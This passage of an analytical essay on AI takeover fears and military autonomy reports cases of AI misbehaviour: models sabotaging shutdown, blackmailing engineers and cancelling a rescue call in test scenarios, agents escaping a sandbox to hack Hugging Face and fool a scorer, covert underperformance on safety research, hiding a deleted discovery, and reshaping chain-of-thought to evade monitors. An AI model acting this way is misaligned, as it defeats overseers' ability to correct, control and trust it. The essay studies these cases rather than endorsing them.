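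Testing is hardest when the machine's advice is both strange and possibly brilliant. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the American Civil War. In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant left his supply lines behind and marched between two enemy forces to take Vicksburg. The plan worked, although it went against accepted principles and his subordinate, General William Tecumseh Sherman, had not seen its potential. A commander who receives such a plan from a machine that can't explain itself can reject it, which keeps the choice in human hands but gives up whatever advantage the machine had. The alternative is to trust the machine on the very point where the commander has been trained to think it is wrong.

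Automation bias may lead officers to accept a system's recommendations too readily, and Lipsky doubts that a young lieutenant would resist a system with a reputation for superhuman intelligence. The problem could reach beyond the battlefield. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) discusses the prospect of AI entering decisions about whether to go to war.

### What would refute "never"

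"Never" covers every army and every future war, so a single exception would refute the claim. American law and the US Army's respect for initiative can't rule out an exception in another country, or in a war that America is losing.

Command, in the sense of formal authority, would pass to a machine if a government gave it the recognised right to issue orders, so that a soldier who ignored one was disobeying a superior. Skynet receives something close to this in the film. This may well never happen, because a government can get nearly all the benefits of automation while still issuing orders in a human officer's name. But that offers little comfort, because officers could keep formal authority throughout a war that machines were running.

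If command means having the real power to decide, a counterexample would be a force in which software decided for days at a time whom to attack, where to move and what losses to accept, and the commanders could not realistically overrule it. A warship's gun on its automatic setting is not a counterexample, because the crew has set narrow limits on what it may shoot. Neither is one hasty approval of a target chosen by a machine, since officers have always had to trust some reports without checking them.

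Such a case would be hard to recognise from outside. Counting how often officers reject the machine's advice wouldn't be enough, because an officer who approves everything may be doing so without checking, or because the advice is right. A better test is to plant errors in the advice and see how many the officers catch. Lipsky has proposed something similar for training, in which the army deliberately gives its leaders faulty models during exercises and grades them on whether they notice when the battlefield on the screen differs from the one in front of them.

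## The argument that Terminator talk distracts from present harms

Some people argue that warnings about extinction take attention that should go to the harm AI is doing now, such as discrimination, deepfakes and invasions of privacy. A person can accept this argument and still believe that humans might lose control of AI, but many who accept it also doubt the danger. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who said in 2024 that it was "very unlikely and speculative" that AI would destroy humanity, and that dwelling on the idea drew attention away from more important things.

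A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, gives two reasons for the complaint that Terminator talk distracts from present harms. The first is that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that this portrayal lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

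The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is suspicious of warnings about AI because some of the people who make them also invest heavily in it. Her research institute, DAIR (2023), agreed with parts of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told PopSci that exploited labour, stolen data and AI's use of resources were among the harms going unnoticed (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*).

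### Does the talk have these effects?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from such statements. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Company heads dominate the debate about AI policy and argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies steer the debate towards future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their proposed laws at future systems.

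The other premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Company heads are prominent in the debate, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. Companies also talk about present faults when their reputation is at stake. Google's chief executive, for example, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

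The veto is the most useful of these examples. Doomsday talk had led to a bill in California, although *Nature*'s editors thought such talk weakened the case for regulation. The governor rejected the bill partly because it might burden AI companies.

In Europe, by contrast, warnings about extinction may have helped the AI industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, notes that the European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an extinction warning from the heads of AI companies, and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits the theory, but she may have wanted a weaker Act for other reasons,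 such as fear that European companies would fall behind.

Swoboda and colleagues add that public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it still get funding. That rules out a collapse, but talk of extinction could still have kept interest and funding lower than they would otherwise have been. For example, an ethics group's budget might have risen from 10 to 12 when it would have risen to 15 without such talk.

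Nobody can observe how much attention present harms would have received without Terminator talk, but some figures are evidence against a large loss. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 4,226 research papers on AI ethics and 2,182 on AI safety between 2020 and 2025, so safety has not crowded ethics out of academic research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed links among more than 6,000 papers and found that the two fields work largely apart, though they may still compete for grants. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage around the world, found that existential risk came fifth among six kinds of AI risk, ahead of only environmental damage.

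*Whose Safety?* finds that safety researchers neglect present harms. Almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. Few studied the people affected by AI or the institutions that use it, although researchers have documented harm to Black communities through studies of this kind. But 72% of the papers were about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well, so the neglect seems to come more from studying models in isolation than from worrying about extinction.

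### How unlikely a disaster has to be before people can ignore it

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price thinks *Nature*'s editors overlooked a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. AI might kill eight billion people, so Price suggests that the acceptable risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at roughly 1 in 10 million.

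One objection is that this rule would let anyone stop anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and surveys of AI researchers support this. His rule is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it isn't enough to decide how to spend the next million pounds, because that also depends on how much good the money would do. The money might do more good fixing a known fault in the software that decides benefit claims than guarding against a superintelligence that nobody yet knows how to align. Price accepts that time and money are limited, but he thinks one community should work on both kinds of risk, since the same regulators will have to deal with both.

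### What happened when people read the warnings

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

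Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

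The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines on the average rating. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
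| Immediate harm is likely | 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter | 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the margins of error make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In every group of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

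This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract people from present harms such as deepfakes. But the participants answered straight after reading, so the experiments can't show what years of such headlines do. Participants also didn't have to choose between the dangers. They could rate both nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

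*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the question as contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that such talk simply distracts individuals, but says the effects on funding, political agendas and regulators remain open. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least, while jobs and children mobilised them most. A subject that moves so few people is unlikely to stop the public from caring about other AI issues, though it may still preoccupy officials.

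### Human folly

Another argument for paying less attention to an AI takeover is that people are the real problem. Swoboda and colleagues call it the argument from human frailty, which covers ignorance and carelessness as well as greed and malice. On this view, AI can threaten humanity only if someone designs it badly, trusts it too much, misuses it or fails to regulate it. Correcting these failings would reduce the danger, and people have good reasons to correct them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, for example, blamed the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". LeCun similarly blamed badly designed sandboxes for the break-in at Hugging Face.

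Swoboda and colleagues doubt that folly is always necessary, because several research groups could each do something sensible and the combination could still be dangerous. The two rival lenders that each gain by dropping human review are in a similar position. A defender could call the failure to coordinate folly too, but if every bad outcome counts as folly, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

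The argument's last step is weaker still. People often have to study a disaster to find out which mistakes lead to it. For example, letting an agent copy files between servers looks harmless until someone asks whether it could copy itself. People may also be unable to correct their failings well enough. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which is a poor sign for humanity's judgement.

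Even when human folly causes accidents, correcting it may not be the best way to prevent them. Tired pilots make mistakes, and airlines can't prevent all fatigue, so engineers design aircraft in which one mistake is less likely to kill everyone on board. The frailty argument is right that better management and regulation would prevent many AI accidents, but that doesn't mean researchers can stop worrying about what the machine does when management fails.

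### "You've seen too many films"

Critics often put the distraction argument in terms of science fiction. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings by urging people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people worried about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times".

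The comparison can point to a real mistake, since anyone who expects a computer to suddenly start hating people probably got the idea from a film. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) observes that careful writers on AI warn about a system that is indifferent to people, while popular culture tends to depict a malevolent one that sends robots to gun down crowds.

Green's remark suggests where the worry came from but doesn't identify a mistake of this kind. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained their results.

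An idea's origin matters when people have no other reason to believe it. If people fear AI only because of *The Terminator*, their fear isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. Meeting an idea only in science fiction is also some reason to doubt it, since science fiction includes things nobody is about to build, such as faster-than-light spaceships. Neither point affects Russell's coffee robot argument, which doesn't rely on any film.

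Yudkowsky writes in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first ask whether he means something like the *Terminator* films. He rejects the comparison because a story is not evidence. For the same reason, critics can't use the films as evidence that the danger is imaginary.

### A "Skynet scary world"

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides' negotiations broke down. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave his side to Pirate Wires (2026) in March. He believed Anthropic had leaked the talks to the press and found it suspicious that the leaks focused on two issues, "autonomous weapons Skynet scary world, and this mass surveillance stuff".

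Michael said "Skynet" described Anthropic's publicity. He said he had found 25 pages of restrictions in the contract, including one on planning strikes, and had spent three months arguing over individual scenarios. By his account, the press then heard about the two issues that sounded most terrifying and made the Trump administration look worst. He called them "red herrings" and thought Anthropic wanted to attract OpenAI's researchers and customers who disliked Trump.

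Michael did not deny wanting autonomous weapons. His reasons were that hundreds of drones might attack a base while the soldiers were asleep, or a hypersonic missile might leave 90 seconds to respond. He said the armed forces were developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). He considered automatic missile defence in space low-risk because it would only target incoming weapons.

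In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" for national defence, but objected that today's AI is not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary oversight doesn't exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted. If Anthropic's concern was reliability and oversight, calling it "Skynet" confuses the risk that a weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier with the risk that it turns on its owners.

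Michael was right that the subject attracted frightening coverage. A week before his interview, Gizmodo's *I Never Would've Guessed the Skynet Problem Would Come* had already used the name as a warning, though it also quoted Amodei's point about reliability. But an issue that makes alarming headlines can still be serious. Michael's missile example is a good argument for automation where there are no bystanders and no time for a person to decide, but it doesn't show that a language model can safely choose targets in a city. He says Anthropic was open to an exception for the missile case, though Anthropic disputes his description of that exchange.

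Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction. But he calls it "ludicrous" to suggest putting any current language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, in comments that Marcus reprints in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. So people can worry about reliability without believing in anything like the film. In this dispute, a Pentagon official and a journalist alarmed by the Pentagon's plans both talked of Skynet, which distracted from a present danger.

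In September 2026 Michael responded to a warning much closer to the film. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, had written that people inside the industry believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Michael called such thinking a "doom loop" and attributed it to fear of data centres and fear of change. He also said that the free market, and cooperation among companies and with the government, could reduce the harm. People can test that last claim against what companies and governments do, but Coxon's warning could be right even if his readers are afraid of change.

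## Do today's AI systems act against their instructions?

AI systems sometimes act against their instructions, though how often depends on the model, the task and the wording of the instructions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers an advantage they don't have when studying people. This text, called the chain of thought, often shows the purpose of a model's plan, though it is not a complete record of what produces the model's behaviour.

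### Models that interfered with being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, Palisade told the model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. It counted a model as resisting if the model answered more problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

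The set-up resembles the robot that has an off switch and is rewarded only for finishing its task. A shutdown was almost certain and tampering had no obvious downside, so a system that aimed only to solve problems would do better by tampering.

Palisade's full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish their tasks. Grok 4 was particularly persistent. News Ghana gives its rate as 92.6%, falling only to 72% when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Strangely, the rate rose to 97% when they moved that order to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and should carry more authority.

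The main objection is that the models had conflicting instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's test and found a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main job. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance stopped. But Palisade had already told OpenAI's models something similar, that the instruction to allow a shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not end it. So ambiguity seems to explain Gemini's behaviour, but only part of what Grok 4 and OpenAI's models did.

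Models also resisted more often when Palisade told them they would "never run again", as TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* reports. This looks like an urge to survive, but the task could still be the reason, because a model that will never run again can't finish its problems later.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. It distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe, and it suggests that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair, because a model that carries on with maths problems after a confusing message hasn't shown that it would resist shutdown even if this led to catastrophe.

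### Blackmail at an invented company

In tests that year, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 the job of assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails. Some of them implied that the company would soon replace the model, and others suggested that the engineer responsible was having an affair. News Ghana reports that in about 84% of runs, the model threatened to expose the affair to prevent its replacement.

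Anthropic's study "Agentic Misalignment" tested similar scenarios on models from several companies. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces part of the text. Models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do things like blackmail and corporate espionage when they met obstacles to their goals. In the most extreme scenario, the executive who was going to shut the model down was trapped in a server room with little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 94%.

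The researchers wrote these scenarios to push the model towards blackmail. They closed off gentler ways of avoiding replacement and left evidence of an affair where the model would find it, so the 84% is very weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. But under the right pressure, the models acted to protect themselves even though nobody had programmed them to.

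### The break-in at Hugging Face

By mid-2026, cheating had become common in tests of the newest models. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five of them on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that METR, which measures how long AI can work on its own, could not confidently assess OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often.

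In July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to find out how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

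The agents got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the research groups METR and Redwood Research produced at OpenAI's invitation. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

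| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May and June | During training, agents find ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. One OpenAI team notices some of this in late May. |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI repairs the system and restarts its tests without understanding how serious the problem is. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detects them and cuts them off. |
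| 13 to 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 and 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly. |

Hugging Face therefore caught the intruders first. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said truthfully that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but omitted that this happened days after the attack had ended. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

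Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July. Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An employee who worked on the report noticed that the agents only ever simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud systems. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first statement and published its full report on 26 August, the same day the outside investigators published theirs.

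The involvement of a second company, Modal Labs, became public on 28 July. Modal rents out computing power, and one of its customers had left a program open to anyone on the internet. According to Modal's chief technology officer in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026), the agents used the program as a base but did not breach Modal's own platform. OpenAI said its models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four services.

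The known damage was limited. The intruders obtained credentials and some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI stopped the remaining tests, locked away the unreleased model and paused some of its training of new models.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the automated scorer. Early accounts had said that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right codes anyway. But they expected the scorer to check *how* they had found the codes and reject them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the attack gained them nothing.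 They could have submitted their codes on the first evening.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had agreed with the company to answer seven questions. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. They also had to rely on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their figures are therefore approximate, but OpenAI's own report also says that the agents kept attacking because of what they expected the scorer to check.

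### A warning shot or a careless test

OpenAI and Nate Soares both called the incident a "warning shot", and Yoshua Bengio called it a "wake-up call". Soares told AP that the lesson was to not make AI any smarter (*OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control*, 2026). A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development.

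Others thought the talk of rogue AI was overblown. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, argued that these systems did what OpenAI had set them up to do, which was to get past restrictions and break into servers. Language models often produce odd plans, he wrote, and OpenAI carelessly let a program carry one out unsupervised. He concluded that "Skynet isn't about to gain sentience." Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American much the same: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." John Thickstun of Cornell University pointed out to AP that investors take stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

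The sceptics are right that OpenAI was careless. It later found that the settings it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also had software for monitoring chains of thought but was not running it on these tests. The software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

But the agents went beyond their instructions. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. The agents' reasoning supports him. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and went on. Another waited until a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and treated that as permission. A few agents called the attack unethical and refused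 to take part, so the instructions were clear enough for some of them to recognise the limits. Newport described one program following one odd plan, but he was writing in July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents had divided the work among themselves.

Anthropic had also reported that its Mythos model got out of a test environment and onto the internet to email a researcher about a task (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

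### What the agents were after

Much of what happened in July fits Zador and LeCun's claim that AI has no urge to dominate. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents reasoned about falsifying the records of their actions, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. The agents didn't put their own survival first either, and some wrecked their own attempts or ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked.

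Even so, the agents collected passwords, internet access and control over other computers, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered anything that might help the group. It traced part of this behavior to training. During one run, agents probed the limits of their test environment more and more often, and training then reinforced the habit. Like the imaginary booking agent that learned to use a colleague's password, they had picked up tendencies nobody had asked for.

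*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) reports behaviour uncomfortably close to that of Russell's coffee robot. Models controlled a simulated robot that had a package to deliver and a gun among its tools. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Thirty runs of a simulation aren't many, and a model may treat the scene as a video game. But if the difference between the models is real, training can probably prevent such behaviour, as LeCun expects, and some companies released models without preventing it.

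The evidence supports the narrow claim that these systems aren't driven by a desire for power. But it contradicts the conclusion that they will therefore pursue only the goals people set, and an agent can do a lot of damage while pursuing a high test score.

### Worse work on safety research

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published the report "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks". OpenAI staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they used it for safety research. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

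To test this, OpenAI took pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content and changed only the names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version, against about 16% in the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI then removed different kinds of runs to see what was behind the difference:

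| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning shows even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Almost all of the gap comes from runs in which the model's reasoning included some ethical doubt, usually without any stated decision to do less. This fits OpenAI's simplest explanation, excessive caution, but doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work. Much safety research looks like wrongdoing because it involves tasks such as training a model to evade monitors. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by 50%.

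OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, although it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't know the exact cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during training. In some tests, one of the automated graders scored quiet underperformance higher than either open refusal or full effort.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the behaviour was "not all that malicious" in spirit, since the model seemed uncomfortable with training other models to misbehave. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, replied that a well-aligned model would say that it didn't want to help. Both comments appear in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Nanda's point matters more in practice, because a researcher can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or using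 another model, but a researcher who gets poor work without explanation may conclude that a good safety method doesn't work.

Moral objections can lead a model to hide things in other settings, too. In Kezin, hronir and Chua's *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (2026), models played a research agent that had made a dangerous discovery and whose reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6 deleted the discovery without reporting it in 57% of runs. Many people might approve of that decision but would still want to know about it. Astra rarely deleted anything in this test, and said so when it did, so a model that is open in one situation may not be open in another.

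It is uncertain how common this is in ordinary work. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of OpenAI employees' safety requests and 0.11% of their capabilities requests. These rates are low, but they count only cases in which the model wrote its decision down. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI had warned in September that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

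### Catching it in time

Evidence on whether newer models disobey less often is mixed. In a test that OpenAI built after the July incident, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards did so in 48% of cases, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. But the UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite result in simulated networks, where Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra often noted the limits of its task and then went past them. As in the shutdown tests, clearer instructions helped, and attacks fell substantially once the testers said that anything they hadn't listed was off limits.

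Reading a model's chain of thought may also become less useful for catching such behaviour. When OpenAI told models to alter their reasoning in a particular way, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases at one typical length, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. A model with that much control could keep a plan out of its visible reasoning. So far OpenAI has mainly seen evasion when testers asked for it, and it says Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol overall. However, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that Astra's successor shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

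None of these cases was a full loss of control, where people have no clear way to regain it. For more than a week, OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, but it stopped them after it found out. This is only weak evidence that people can switch off a misbehaving system, because the agents were trying to fool a scorer, whereas a system trying to keep running would have focused on resisting OpenAI.

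OpenAI has become faster at noticing problems. On 20 September another of its research models got onto the internet during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had said that after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that the company is also developing automated shutdown. That would remove the human delay, provided that the models don't interfere with it as some did in Palisade's tests.

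## Are armed forces handing decisions to machines?

Armed forces began handing some firing decisions to machines decades ago, mostly to stop missiles that arrive too fast for people to react. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun with an automatic setting, on its ships since 1980. Some tanks carry launchers that destroy an incoming rocket within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for a person to approve the shot.

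The claim that a machine will never decide to fire was therefore false long before modern AI. These weapons are the easiest to justify, because they shoot at missiles and only near whatever they protect. Even so, such systems have killed people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

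Weapons that attack can work this way too. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area listening for radar signals and dives into a radar it detects. The person who launches it picks the area but not the radar. This takes very little intelligence, because the radar's own signal reveals its location. AI lets weapons recognise targets that transmit nothing, such as a parked lorry or a man with a rifle.

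### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, but the political scientist Michael Horowitz complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often say it does.

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised it, as far as the public record shows, in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the required judgement is broad involvement in deciding how, when,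 where and why to use a weapon. The policy does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand, nor does it prohibit autonomous weapons.

Suppose a commander sends armed drones over a stretch of desert for an hour to destroy any tank of a particular model. The commander has checked that the attack would be lawful and that no civilians or friendly tanks are likely to be there. The drones find and attack the tanks without further human approval. They count as autonomous weapons, and the commander's decision to launch them could supply the human judgement. If the commander had instead picked out one formation of tanks, the same drones would count as semi-autonomous, because a person would have selected the target.

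Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops can use them. They check, for example, that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it breaks off the attack or gets an operator's input. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when the military need is urgent, but the Pentagon now has to tell Congress about any waiver.

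Defensive weapons don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them, they shoot at objects rather than people, and they are for local defence, for instance of a crewed ship or staffed base. A ship's gun on its automatic setting meets these conditions.

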